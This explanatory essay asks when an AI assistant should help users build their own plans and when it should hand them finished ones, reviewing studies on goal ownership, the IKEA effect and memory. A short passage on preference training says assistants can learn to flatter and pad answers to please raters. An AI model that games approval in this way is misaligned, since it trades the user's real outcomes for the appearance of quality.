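# When an AI assistant should help users build their own plans instead of supplying finished ones

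## What is the difference between giving someone a plan and helping them build one?

AI assistants (chatbots and agents built on large language models) write plans for people, such as training schedules, revision timetables, household budgets and steps towards a new job. A finished plan is one the assistant writes in full. In a user-built plan, the main choices and wording come from the user, with or without help. An assistant can produce a finished plan in seconds, and it will often look better than what the user would have written. But the user still has to carry it out, and people may be less inclined to act on a plan that someone else made.

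Take Hanna, an office worker who wants to be able to run five kilometres. She asks an assistant to help her run three times a week after work. She owns running shoes, has not run for some years, and usually has to stay late on Wednesdays, which she does not think to mention. The assistant could help her in at least four ways.

The assistant could write Hanna a finished eight-week plan with runs at six o'clock on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. She would start with one minute of running for every two minutes of walking, and the share of running would increase each week. She would read the plan and accept all of it, including the Wednesday runs.

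The assistant could offer Hanna several plans: run home from the office, change at home and run in the park, or join a club that meets twice a week and do the third run alone. She chooses one, but her options are limited to plans the assistant put together.

The assistant could comment on the user's draft. Hanna writes that she will run on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday evenings. The assistant points out that "evening" doesn't specify a starting time and that running two days in a row gives a beginner little rest, and Hanna rewrites the sentence herself.

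The assistant could instead ask Hanna only questions, such as which evenings she usually has free, where she would run, what happened the last time she tried to take up running, and what she will do when a meeting runs late. Hanna then writes the plan from her answers, and she probably rules out Wednesday when she answers the first question. The assistant contributes no content, although its choice of questions still steers her.

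*Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a set of chatbots that separated similar kinds of help. In the paper, "guidance" means a fixed series of steps. "Suggestions" are three examples at each step, which the chatbot fits to what the user has already told it and shows before the user writes an answer. "Feedback" comes after the user has written something. The chatbot stays on a step and asks about whatever is missing until the answer is complete. In one sample exchange, a user proposes to act "this evening". The chatbot without feedback accepts this and moves on, while the one with feedback asks for a more concrete moment. The researchers also told the feedback chatbot not to give examples, to keep it distinct from the one that made suggestions. None of the chatbots wrote the whole plan for the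 user, so the experiment compares ways of helping people build plans and doesn't test giving them a finished one.

Ordinary conversations mix these kinds of help. An assistant may write a full schedule and then ask whether the days suit the user. The cases differ in how many of the decisions the user has made by the end.

### Goals, plans and things that are complete on delivery

Hanna's request contains a goal and the beginning of a plan. A goal is the result a person wants, here to run five kilometres. A plan is the set of steps, times and places for reaching it, and "three times a week after work" settles only some of those. Psychologists make a similar distinction. Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer (2021), in *If-then planning*, separate goal intentions, such as wanting to eat more fruit, from if-then plans, which tie an action to a cue, such as eating an apple first whenever looking for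 a snack. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, contrast the intention to finish a paper with the intention to spend Monday morning working on it.

An assistant can supply the goal, the plan or both, and these may have quite different effects. According to *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026), research on goal setting distinguishes between goals that people set alone, set jointly with someone else, or receive. A person's plan can come from a different source than their goal. Many runners, for example, choose their own race and then take the training schedule from a book.

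This makes the evidence harder to interpret, because most direct evidence on AI concerns goals. Chi and colleagues found that people acted less on goals an AI had written for them, but the AI in their experiment chose the aims as well as the wording, whereas Hanna already has her own aim. She might plausibly also feel less attached to a schedule she did not write, but someone who already wants the result may not mind much who wrote the schedule.

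Much of what people ask of assistants needs no follow-through. If Hanna wants an email telling her manager that she will leave at half past five on Mondays, the job is over once she sends it, and a better draft is a better result. Chi and colleagues contrast emails like this with personal goals, whose value lies in the behaviour that comes afterwards. People feel less ownership of AI-written emails too, but Chi and colleagues regard the downside there as mostly social.

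The assistant will carry out some tasks itself, such as entering the runs in Hanna's calendar or ordering her a reflective vest. Her motivation hardly matters for these, and she only needs to check what it did. A single request can include both these tasks and ones the user has to do. The question of who should write the plan arises for the user's part, which in Hanna's case is the running.

### Follow-through

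Follow-through means how far, if at all, a person carries out the plan. People often fail to follow through, with or without AI. Bieleke and colleagues report that only about half of the people who intend to be physically active do so. Their figure comes from *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (2013), a meta-analysis by Rhodes and de Bruijn that pools the results of ten studies covering 3,899 people. Of all participants, 42% intended to meet public health guidelines for exercise and did, while 36% intended to and did not. Most of the rest neither intended to nor did. The intention-behaviour gap is the share of intenders who fail, so 36 ÷ (36 + 42), or 46%.

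That number is a baseline for people with intentions, some of whom may have had no real plan. It is also crude because it sorts people into those who succeed and those who fail, which Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2026) criticise in *Beyond the cross-section*. If Hanna plans twelve runs in a month and makes nine, a strict count puts her with the people who never ran. Jekauc and colleagues also point to a study in which about half of the variance in exercise intentions, and more than three quarters of the variance in daily activity, was within individuals from one day to another. They insist that researchers measure the behaviour the person intended, matching its target, action, context and time. Asking Hanna how active she was last week would count a Sunday bike ride but wouldn't show whether she ran after work as planned.

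Sheeran and Webb list many reasons why people fail to act on their intentions. People forget, sometimes within seconds. In one experiment, 8% of healthy young participants forgot an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24% did when something else divided their attention. People also miss the right moment, neglect to prepare, or have second thoughts when the time comes. Once they have started, competing goals and old habits get in the way, and many avoid checking their progress because they would rather not know.

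A good plan can deal with several of these problems by including a fixed starting time, a bag packed in the morning and a fallback for days when a meeting overruns. An assistant may well think of all three where Hanna would think of one. A better plan can therefore make people more likely to follow through, so a finished plan doesn't necessarily start at a disadvantage.

The central question is when the gain in quality from a finished plan outweighs any loss in follow-through. A rough way to put it is to multiply two numbers for each plan: the benefit *Q* that the user would get from carrying it out completely, and the share *F* of it that the user actually carries out. The finished plan is the better help when

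*Q*(finished) × *F*(finished) > *Q*(user-built) × *F*(user-built).

Suppose Hanna would carry out 75% of a plan she had built herself, and the assistant's schedule would do her 30% more good than her own plan if she followed either one in full. She would be better off with the schedule if she carried out more than about 58% of it (0.75 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.58), and with her own plan if she carried out less.

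The formula is incomplete. Doing half of a training plan may bring more or less than half the benefit, and a beginner can get hurt by following a bad plan too faithfully. The formula also leaves out the time Hanna spends building a plan. Still, it shows that neither number alone determines the result, and that comparing the two plans on paper can at best estimate *Q*.

### How researchers compare the two

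Comparing people who asked for finished plans with people who wrote their own would give a misleading estimate of *F*, because those who write their own may be more motivated from the start. Random assignment avoids this problem by letting a coin toss or a computer decide who gets which kind of help, so that motivation, free evenings and fitness are similar across the groups on average. With enough participants, a later difference too large to be due to chance comes from the help itself. This protection weakens when many people drop out before the follow-up, especially if more leave one group than the other.

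Researchers often express the size of a difference as the effect size *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. In an invented trial, everyone plans twelve runs over four weeks. People who build their own plans complete 8 runs on average and people given finished plans complete 6, with a standard deviation of 4 in both groups. Then *d* = (8 − 6) ÷ 4 = 0.5, or half a standard deviation.

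Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends converting *d* into a more intuitive number, the chance that a random person from one group scores higher than a random person from the other. For a *d* of 0.5 and roughly bell-shaped scores, that chance is about 64%, where 50% would mean no difference. So even in this trial, many people with finished plans ran more than many people with plans of their own.

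By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Lakens calls these benchmarks arbitrary and gives the example of a programme that reliably lowers suicide rates with a *d* of only 0.1. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* adds that a small effect that recurs often can matter more in total than a large but rare one, so even a small effect could matter for something a person does three times a week.

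What the researchers measured also matters, because a large *d* on a questionnaire does not guarantee a large *d* in behaviour. Sheeran and Webb cite a meta-analysis of experiments that aimed to strengthen people's intentions, in which a medium-to-large change in intention produced a change in behaviour of only *d* = 0.36.

Random assignment can show that one kind of help led to more running, but not why. To study why, researchers use mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. A commonly proposed step is psychological ownership, the feeling that a goal or plan is one's own. Suppose that, in the invented trial, receiving a finished plan lowers ownership by 2 points on a seven-point scale, and that among people who got the same kind of help, each extra point of ownership is associated with half a run more. The estimated effect through ownership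 is then 2 × 0.5 = 1 run, which accounts for one of the two missing runs.

The second of those numbers is the weak point, because the coin toss decided who received a finished plan but not who felt ownership. Participants who felt more ownership may also have had more free evenings or already enjoyed running, and either could produce the same pattern even if ownership had no effect. Measuring ownership before the running starts rules out the possibility that the runs created the feeling, but not that something else caused both. The same doubt applies to research outside AI. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 92 studies and identified planning as one of the links between intending to exercise and exercising, but steadier working hours might explain both the planning and the exercise. A stronger test would change the intermediate step, ownership or planning,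 directly in a separate experiment.

### How approval shapes an assistant

Developers have their own reasons to care about the difference between a plan that looks good and one that people carry out, because of how they train assistants. In preference training, people choose the better of two responses to the same request, or give a single response a thumbs up or down. Developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, then adjust the assistant so that its responses score higher. The method works partly because judging an answer is much easier than writing a good one.

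Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes such preference data as a proxy signal, meaning a quick measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. Raters are known to favour flattery and long answers, and the assistant can pick up both habits. The preferred response also only has to be better than the alternative shown to the rater.

An immediate judgement is a decent proxy for an email, since the reader can see most of what matters, but a much weaker one for Hanna's running. A rater who compares an eight-week schedule with four questions about free evenings has to choose weeks before anyone could know which of them got her running. The rater is also usually someone other than Hanna. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, so the rater may not want to run at all.

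## Do people act less on goals that an AI wrote for them?

The best evidence that people act less on goals an AI wrote for them is an experiment by Chi and colleagues, who followed people for two weeks after they either wrote their own goals or received some from an AI. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment yet, so the answer depends heavily on the details of this one study.

The researchers recruited 470 US adults in early 2026, excluding anyone who had already made New Year's resolutions. Participants first wrote at least 100 words about the past year, such as where their time and energy had gone and what they had found rewarding or frustrating. The researchers then randomly assigned them to two groups. The first group read a short explanation of SMART goals, which are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, and wrote three of their own. For the second group, OpenAI's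 GPT-5.2 wrote three SMART goals from each person's reflection, phrased as if the person had written them. Participants in this group retyped the AI's goals word for word, so that both groups did a similar amount of typing. All goals were 30 to 50 words long.

Everyone then rated their goals. Two weeks later, 332 people returned (a similar proportion of each group) and reported for each goal whether they had taken at least one concrete action towards it.

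| Measure | Self-written goals | AI-written goals | Difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality on the SMART criteria (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 | 2.26 |
| Psychological ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| Importance (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Confidence in achieving the goal (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Expected difficulty (1–7) | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |
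| Clarity (1–7) | 6.07 | 6.18 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Goals acted on after two weeks (out of 3) | 1.95 | 1.43 | about 0.55 |

The quality scores come from another language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but human raters who judged 90 of the goals also strongly preferred the AI's. The people who had to carry out the goals rated the AI's much lower on importance, measured as agreement with the statement "I feel that this goal reflects what I truly want". They also felt less capable of achieving the AI's goals, even though they thought those goals were easier. The researchers had expected better-formed goals to make people at least as confident of success.

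After two weeks, 72.8% of the people who wrote their own goals had acted on two or more of them, against 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. The effect on the number of goals acted on was medium (*d* = 0.55, calculated from the paper's test statistic) and less than half the size of the effect on ownership. On average, the AI group acted on 27% fewer goals (1.43 against 1.95). If acting on a goal is a fair stand-in for follow-through, an AI-written goal would have to be worth about 36% more to the person to make up for that. The SMART scores don't measure how much a goal is worth to the person, because a goal can be specific, measurable and realistic and still aim at something the person doesn't much want.

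At the two-week follow-up, the AI group still felt less ownership of its goals, averaging 4.23 compared with 5.84 in the other group. Some people might come to see such a goal as their own after a month or two of working on it, though.

### Why a goal might feel like one's own

Chi and colleagues explain the result with Pierce, Kostova and Dirks's theory of psychological ownership, which says people come to feel that something is theirs in three ways: by controlling it, by investing themselves in it, and by getting to know it intimately. If Hanna works out her own running plan, she chooses the evenings, puts thought into the choice, and knows why she left out Wednesday. If she receives a finished plan, she may get none of this, even if the plan is sensible.

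Research on consumer products has found something similar, known as the IKEA effect. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, had some students assemble a plain storage box and let others inspect a preassembled one. The builders bid an average of $0.78 of their own money for the box, and the others bid $0.48. In another experiment, people who had folded an origami frog or crane bid $0.23 for it, while other people bid $0.05 for the same clumsily folded animals. The makers valued their work almost as highly as outsiders valued origami by experienced folders ($0.27).

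However, this effect depended on the work succeeding. People who built a Lego set bid twice as much for it as for their partner's set, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant if they had taken their own set apart. The effect also faded when people didn't get to finish. Norton and colleagues open with a story about instant cake mix, which sold better after manufacturers changed the recipe so that cooks had to add an egg, though they note that the increase probably had several causes. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?*, a 2025 paper on creative writing with AI, uses the story to examine which part of the work a writer needs to keep.

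The original experiments were small, and later research suggests a more modest effect. In *When labor leads to persuasion*, Pelled (2023) pooled 45 studies and found that making or customising a product raised its value to the maker by *d* = 0.57 on average. Correcting for unpublished studies with weak results reduced this to 0.38. The effect on feelings of ownership was larger, at 0.85 across 13 studies. For digital products that people assembled without customising them, the effect on value was 0.29 and could have been due to chance.

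That last figure may help explain why retyping did so little for the AI group. Copying out about 100 words takes some effort but involves no decisions. Without a third group that only read the AI's goals, it is hard to tell whether retyping raised ownership slightly or just annoyed people. Research on the IKEA effect mostly measures how much people like a thing or would pay for it. It supports the idea that making something creates a feeling of ownership, but provides little evidence on whether people use things more when they have made them themselves.

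### Did the loss of ownership cause the loss of action?

Chi and colleagues used mediation analysis to test this. Ownership statistically accounted for 84% to 108% of the differences in commitment, importance and confidence. (A share above 100% means that among people with equal ownership, the remaining difference was slightly in the opposite direction.) SMART quality accounted for none of these differences. But participants answered all the questions within minutes, and some were very similar. For example, someone who disagrees with "I feel like these are *my* goals" is unlikely to agree that the goals reflect what they truly want.

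Ownership accounted for only 32% of the difference in action two weeks later. The estimated indirect effect was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.81), so the effect through ownership could be almost zero or quite large. Most of the difference has some other explanation. For example, the people who wrote their own goals also remembered them better, which may have helped.

The researchers argue that the causal direction is clear because they measured ownership before anyone could act, but something else could have caused both ownership and action. The obvious candidate is how well the AI guessed what each person wanted. Ownership varied far more in the AI group than in the other (standard deviations of 1.90 and 0.86), and presumably some people received a goal they had already been meaning to set while others received one they had no interest in. A lucky guess would make a person both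 feel that the goal was theirs and act on it, even if the feeling itself had no effect. The random assignment shows that AI-written goals reduced reported action overall, but the evidence that ownership was the reason is much weaker.

### People who doubt their own abilities

Before the experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire about self-efficacy, their general belief that they can do what they set out to do. People with lower self-efficacy lost more ownership when the AI wrote their goals. The resulting loss of commitment was an estimated 1.57 points on the seven-point scale for people one standard deviation below average in self-efficacy, and 1.01 points for people one standard deviation above. Chi and colleagues therefore describe the loss as about 55% larger for people with low self-efficacy.

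They call this a paradox because they think people who doubt themselves are also the most likely to ask an AI for help. That seems plausible, but they infer it from general theories of motivation, and nobody in their experiment had asked for help. The difference was also fairly small, since accounting for it explained only another 1.5% of the variation in ownership. It was a difference in ownership and commitment, and the paper doesn't report that people with low self-efficacy acted on even fewer of the AI's goals.

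*Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) suggests how the problem might develop during a conversation. In the study, 302 people wrote an argumentative essay with GPT-4.1 and rated, after every exchange, how confident they were that they could finish it on their own. Confidence fell by about 0.12 points per exchange on a seven-point scale, and 27% of the writers ended at least two points below where they started. These writers asked the AI to edit their text directly more often than writers whose confidence held steady. Another 11% lost confidence but regained it, and they asked for feedback more often than the writers who never recovered. Writers with steady confidence felt a stronger sense of authorship, and less of their text came from the AI.

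All three groups began with about the same confidence, so starting confidence alone doesn't explain the decline. But Park and colleagues didn't control what the writers asked for. Handing over the editing may have lowered the writers' confidence, or they may have handed it over because they were already losing confidence. An assistant that responds to Hanna's doubts by writing more and more of her plan could set off either process.

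### What else differed between the two groups

The title of the paper by Chi and colleagues attributes the effect to AI authorship, but people in the AI group also couldn't edit a goal, reject it or ask for another. Most assistants allow all of this, and Hanna can tell hers that Wednesdays are no good. The participants had not asked an AI for goals either. People who bring an assistant their own problem may be much more willing to act on the answer, and in a UK trial of AI advice most participants said they had followed it.

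The AI was also at a disadvantage in choosing the goals. The reflection questions covered only the past year, so GPT-5.2 had to guess what people wanted from the next one. The researchers also instructed it to avoid medical and legal topics and to make the three goals clearly different. Someone recovering from an operation could have written three goals about getting better, but the AI was not supposed to. Some of the difference in importance, and perhaps in action, may therefore be because the AI's goals suited people less well.

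The measure of action also has weaknesses. It relied on people's own reports, and someone who has just reread a goal in their own words may be more inclined to say they acted on it. More actions also count towards a vague goal. If Hanna's goal is to "be more active", a walk to the shops counts, but if it is to run at six o'clock on Mondays, only a run does. This would favour the self-written goals, which were less specific. The bias is probably limited, because those goals were still fairly detailed, one action was enough for a yes, and people had to describe what they had done. Some people may also have written down goals they were already working on. Someone who goes to the gym every week could set a gym goal in January and truthfully report progress two weeks later, even if writing it down made no difference.

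It is also unclear how much the result has to do with AI, because no group received goals from another person, such as a coach. Being told that a machine did the creative part of a task may be discouraging in itself. According to Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, Nikolova and colleagues (2026) found that people then see the task as less meaningful and put less effort into it. But in an older experiment, *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) gave 96 people AI-written postcard texts and told them that either an AI or a human ghostwriter had written them. Participants were more inclined to say that a text belonged to the ghostwriter when they thought the ghostwriter was human, so people might well feel just as detached from goals that a human coach had written for them.

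The most important limit for Hanna, who already has her own aim, is that the AI chose people's aims as well as the wording. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, a 2026 paper on working with AI, describes a method for tracing which goals and requirements came from the person and which from the AI, separately from who wrote the words. A fair test of AI-written plans would first ask people what they want to achieve, then randomly decide who writes the plan, and use something like a running watch to record what they do.

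### When the person and the AI both contribute

A user can write a goal alone, copy out one that an AI wrote, or share the work with the AI in many ways. Most research on sharing the work is about texts such as stories and postcards. Researchers can measure whether people feel these texts are their own, but the texts give people nothing to act on.

In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) asked 31 people to produce short stories of 150 to 200 words, either alone or by writing instructions for GPT-3.5. On a seven-point scale, their average sense of ownership was 1.80 when they typed only three words, 3.90 when they had to write at least 50, 4.57 when they had to write at least 150, and 6.29 when they wrote the story themselves. In a second experiment with 34 people, average ownership was still only 4.54 when the prompt had to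 be 200 to 250 words, longer than the finished story.

These numbers are close to those for goals. In the study by Chi and colleagues, participants who gave the AI at least 100 words about their lives rated their ownership of the goals it wrote at 4.19, while people who wrote their own goals rated it at 6.22. The two studies asked different questions, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, both suggest that telling an AI a lot about oneself preserves only some of the feeling of ownership if the AI writes the final version and the person can't change it.

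Giving people a choice may not help much either. In an earlier experiment with GPT-3, run by Draxler and colleagues in 2022, 30 people produced postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI's text, picked one of three AI texts, or received one without a choice. Participants felt much less ownership of all three kinds of AI postcard than of the self-written one, and the three didn't differ reliably. Editing made people feel more in control, but choosing didn't. With only 30 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and few people feel strongly about an imaginary trip. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that Hanna would feel a schedule was her own if she picked it from three finished ones.

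The order of work may matter more. In interviews for *PeerPen* (2026), people who used an AI tool to write supportive replies in online mental health communities said they felt most like authors when they wrote a reply first and the AI then helped improve it. One called this "about a 50-50 effort", while another, who had mostly edited the AI's text, wanted to write first. Yet in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), even people who made only small changes to an AI's draft reported a sense of ownership. Many had found the draft poor or unlike their own voice and tried to fix it, so perhaps a few changes are enough if people care about them. Both findings rely on self-reports, and neither study could show whether participants would have acted differently.

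People may also accept feeling less ownership in exchange for less work. Joshi and Vogel describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people felt less ownership when the AI was the main writer, but would still give up part of their pay for its help. That may be a good trade for a text they are done with once they hand it in.

*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) comes closest to testing shared authorship of goals. In this trial, 517 employed adults in the UK and US each set three career goals for the coming month in one of three randomly assigned ways. Some typed in their goals without any support. Others first answered written questions about their work, what energised them and what they wanted to prioritise. The rest discussed the same subjects for about 22 minutes with an AI coach based on Anthropic's Claude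 Sonnet, which then helped them formulate their goals. People in all three groups chose their own goals.

The analysis covered the 323 people who passed the attention checks and returned two weeks later. Those who had talked to the AI reported more progress than those without support (3.45 against 3.02 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.33). The AI had helped them set much more specific goals, and their commitment was no lower than in the other groups. So an AI can apparently help people set more specific goals without the losses that Chi and colleagues found. But people who answered the written questions reported average progress of 3.34, which didn't differ significantly from the AI group's. Much of the benefit may come from thinking about the goals for 20 minutes, with or without an AI.

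The trial didn't measure ownership, and no group received finished goals, so it can't show how much better shared authorship is than having the AI write everything. Leaving the writing to users also doesn't necessarily motivate them more. The chatbots that Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues tested helped people write better goals but didn't increase their commitment or intention to act.

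## Do people remember a plan better if they made it themselves?

In the experiment by Chi and colleagues, people recalled AI-written goals less well after two weeks than goals they had written themselves. Psychologists have studied a similar pattern since the 1970s called the generation effect, which is the tendency to remember material better after producing it than after only reading it. The effect is well established for lists of words but less certain for texts. It may matter less than expected for plans, because people can write them down and set reminders.

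*The Generation Effect* (Slamecka and Graf, 1978) gave the phenomenon its name. In the first experiment, 24 psychology students each went through 100 cards. Students in the "generate" condition saw one word, the first letter of another, and a rule connecting the two. For example, given "rapid – f" and the rule "synonym", the answer was "fast". Students in the "read" condition saw "rapid – fast". Everyone said both words aloud. When the students later picked the second words out of sets of three, those who had generated the words recognised more of them and were more confident in their choices. In a later experiment with rhyming pairs, there was no such advantage for the printed words that had prompted the answers.

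Slamecka and Graf used strict rules so that both groups would end up with the same words. People who can say whatever they like may choose words that are easy for them to remember anyway. The rules made the comparison cleaner, but they also removed the freedom to choose, which could help people remember real plans. If Hanna writes her own running plan, she can choose a park she already knows and an evening she associates with free time. Her plan might then be easier to remember than the assistant's because of what it contains as well as who wrote it.

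*The generation effect* (Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues, 2007) pooled 445 effect sizes from 86 studies and found that people remembered material they had generated better than material they had read, by an average of 0.40 standard deviations. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,653 estimates of how much people remembered, from 310 experiments in 126 articles. On average, people remembered 58% of what they had generated and 48% of what they had read. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, and correcting for this reduced the difference from 10 percentage points to 8.

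The size of the effect also depends on the experiment's design. The difference was 14 points when the same people generated some items and read others, but only 7 when separate groups did each. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) had already warned that having the same people do both inflates the effect, partly because they may pay more attention to the items they generate. The lower figure is the better guide for Hanna, who will have either her own plan or the assistant's.

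However, the advantage was larger when the test came more than a day later (16 points, compared with 10 on an immediate test). People seemed to forget what they had read faster than what they had generated. That would favour user-built plans, which have to last for weeks, but only 40 of the 804 comparisons had a delay of more than a day.

### From words to texts

A plan is more like a text than like a list of word pairs. Schindler and Richter (2023), in *Text Generation Benefits Learning*, pooled 20 studies with 3,551 participants and found an average advantage of *g* = 0.41 for generating text over reading it. (Hedges' *g* is *d* corrected for small samples.) The average was 0.63 in studies up to 2000 but only 0.28 in later ones. Correcting for studies that may be missing from the literature also gave 0.28, although another test found no sign that selective publication had created the effect.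 After one to two weeks, the advantage was 0.33, so it didn't grow with time as it had for words.

Participants in these studies "generated" a text by filling in missing letters or words, or by putting scrambled sentences or words back in order. They reconstructed something another person had written and made none of the decisions that go into a plan.

The same researchers later failed to find the benefit in their own experiments. *Does text generation improve learning from expository text?* (Schindler and Richter, 2025) reports seven experiments with 631 participants in total. Participants worked through twelve short passages from a psychology textbook, either reading them or putting their sentences back in order, and then wrote down what they remembered about each topic. Reordering didn't improve recall in any experiment, and in four of them people who had only read the passages recalled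 more. In one of those four, which tested recall after a week, readers recalled 34% of the ideas and people who had reordered the sentences recalled 25%. Reordering had an advantage in only one experiment, on a multiple-choice test.

Time pressure may explain part of this. In all four experiments that favoured reading, participants had only two or three minutes per passage, and some of those reordering sentences reported using shortcuts, such as putting sentences with examples at the end. They may have found the right order without thinking much about the content. Without a time limit, people who reordered sentences recalled about as much as readers, but they spent more than 20 minutes on the passages, compared with about 10 for readers. Someone with a finished plan could use the time saved to reread it.

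In *Does generation benefit learning for narrative and expository texts?*, Schindler, Richter and Mar (2024) repeated an influential 1986 experiment as closely as they could. The original found very large effects with 72 students divided into six groups. The new study only partly supported the original pattern, and only among people who completed the generation task almost perfectly. The design they published before collecting data lists recipes among the materials that have shown a generation effect in earlier research. Recipes are probably the closest of these materials to a plan, since they also consist of steps to carry out.

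People who remember a text better don't necessarily understand it better, either. In *Generating Causal Relations in Scientific Texts* (Abel and Hänze, 2019), 199 high-school students read a science text that was either complete or had gaps where they had to choose words such as "because" or "although". Choosing the words did not improve their answers to questions that required inference. So even if Hanna remembers a plan she helped to complete, she may not know how to adapt it.

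### Why producing something helps memory

McCurdy and colleagues tested seven explanations against the experiments they had collected. The first four concern memory for the material itself, and the last three memory for the details around it, such as where a word appeared. All differences are in percentage points.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | Harder tasks help more | Not supported: 18 points for easy tasks, 17 for hard ones |
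| Selective rehearsal | The advantage appears only when the same people generate some items and read others | Not supported: 14 points in that design, but still 7 with separate groups |
| Semantic activation | Only meaningful material benefits | Supported: 13 points for words, 21 for numbers, none for nonsense words |
| Multifactor theory | Generating strengthens memory for an item and for its links to other things, so it helps on every kind of test | Supported: 14 points for recognition, 13 for recall with a cue, 10 for recall without one |
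| Associative strengthening | People also remember surrounding details better | Supported, but only 3 points |
| Item–context trade-off | People remember surrounding details worse | Not supported: 3 points better |
| Processing account | People remember details of meaning or source better, but visual details worse | Supported: 8 points better for the former, 5 worse for the latter |

The multifactor theory, which Hirshman and Bjork helped to develop, has the most support. A student who has to get from "rapid" to "fast" must think about both the word "fast" and its connection to "rapid". That connection makes it easier to recall "fast" when the student sees "rapid" again. A plan needs a similar connection between a situation and an action. Shutting down her computer on Monday should make Hanna think of running.

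The result for mental effort is a reason not to make planning harder for its own sake. Withholding the park's opening hours so that Hanna has to look them up probably won't help her remember to run there. The evidence is limited, though, because McCurdy and colleagues had to rely on each research team's own judgment of what was difficult.

The amount of freedom people had seemed to matter more. In the most constrained tasks, participants got a rule, a cue word and part of the answer, such as "opposite: open – cl___". Intermediate tasks left out the letters, and the freest left out the rule too, so people could respond to "open" with whatever came to mind. When people later tried to recall their answers without a cue, they remembered 48% after the freest tasks, 35% after the intermediate ones and 30% after the most constrained. On recognition tests, the differences were small and could have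 been due to chance.

McCurdy and colleagues suggest that people with more freedom form more connections between their answer and other things they know. Those connections help when people have to recall the answer, but matter less when they only need to recognise it on the page. Free choice also brings back the problem Slamecka and Graf wanted to avoid, because people may choose answers that are easier to remember. According to McCurdy and colleagues, experiments that controlled for this still found a benefit. But the percentages above compare different studies, which may have differed in other ways, and even the freest tasks typically asked for only a word.

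If the finding carries over to plans, an open question such as "How could you fit in a run after work?" should help Hanna remember her plan better than a form with blanks for the day and time would. Choosing between three finished schedules might help even less, because she wouldn't have to produce anything.

### Mistakes and the order of steps

People can also generate something wrong. Slamecka and Graf removed wrong answers before scoring the memory test, so their results cover only cases where people generated the right word. McCurdy and colleagues review research on learning in which people who first guessed wrong still learned more than people who only read the answer, as long as they were then corrected. Without a correction, they might remember the mistake instead. If Hanna's draft has her running on two consecutive days, the assistant should point this out while she is writing, before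 she gets used to the idea.

People who generate a whole list may remember the individual items better but their order worse, according to a research passage quoted in Andy Matuschak's notes on the *Generation effect*. In tests of free recall, the two effects can cancel out, and sometimes people who only read the list do better. McCurdy and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which readers did better on an immediate test, but people who had generated the words forgot less over the next two days. Remembering the order matters much more for an eight-week programme in which each week builds on the last than for three weekly runs.

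Hanna doesn't need to memorise such a programme, however. She can look up the ratio of running to walking for week five when she gets there. She mainly has to remember that she meant to run today, and perhaps what to do if something gets in the way.

### Remembering at the right moment

Prospective memory is psychologists' term for remembering to do something later. It differs from remembering what the plan was. Hanna may be able to recite her plan on Sunday but still go straight home on Monday because she is thinking about work.

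The experiments that McCurdy and colleagues pooled all used recognition or recall tests, in which a researcher asks people to remember, so they don't measure whether people remember without being asked. Recall with a cue comes closest, because a situation in daily life can also serve as a cue, and people rehearse if-then plans partly to strengthen the link between the situation and the action. But people in the laboratory know that the cue calls for an answer, whereas Hanna can shut down a computer without realizing that she is supposed to remember something.

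A rough calculation shows how much memory could contribute to follow-through. The share of a plan that someone carries out, *F*, is the share they remember at the right moment, *R*, multiplied by the share of those remembered steps that they actually do, *A*:

*F* = *R* × *A*

If *A* is the same for both kinds of plan, follow-through falls in proportion to memory. In the experiments with separate groups, people remembered 57% of what they generated and 50% of what they read, which would lower follow-through by about 13%. In the experiments with a delay of more than a day, they remembered 61% and 44%, which would lower follow-through by 27%. That equals the gap in action that Chi and colleagues found, but the match means little because participants in memory experiments often study dozens of unrelated words and forget about half of them, whereas few people would forget half of their three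 goals or weekly runs. If Hanna remembered 95% of the runs in her own plan and 90% of those in a finished one, her follow-through would be only about 5% lower with the finished plan.

A reminder could remove most of even that difference. If the assistant puts the runs in Hanna's calendar and her phone alerts her at half past five, *R* should be close to 100% whoever wrote the plan. So better memory is a fairly weak reason to have users build their own plans when those plans consist of a few scheduled actions. It is a stronger reason when the right moment has no fixed time, as with a plan to take the stairs whenever the lift is busy, or when Hanna has to improvise because a meeting has overrun. A reminder also doesn't raise *A*, since she can dismiss the alert and go home.

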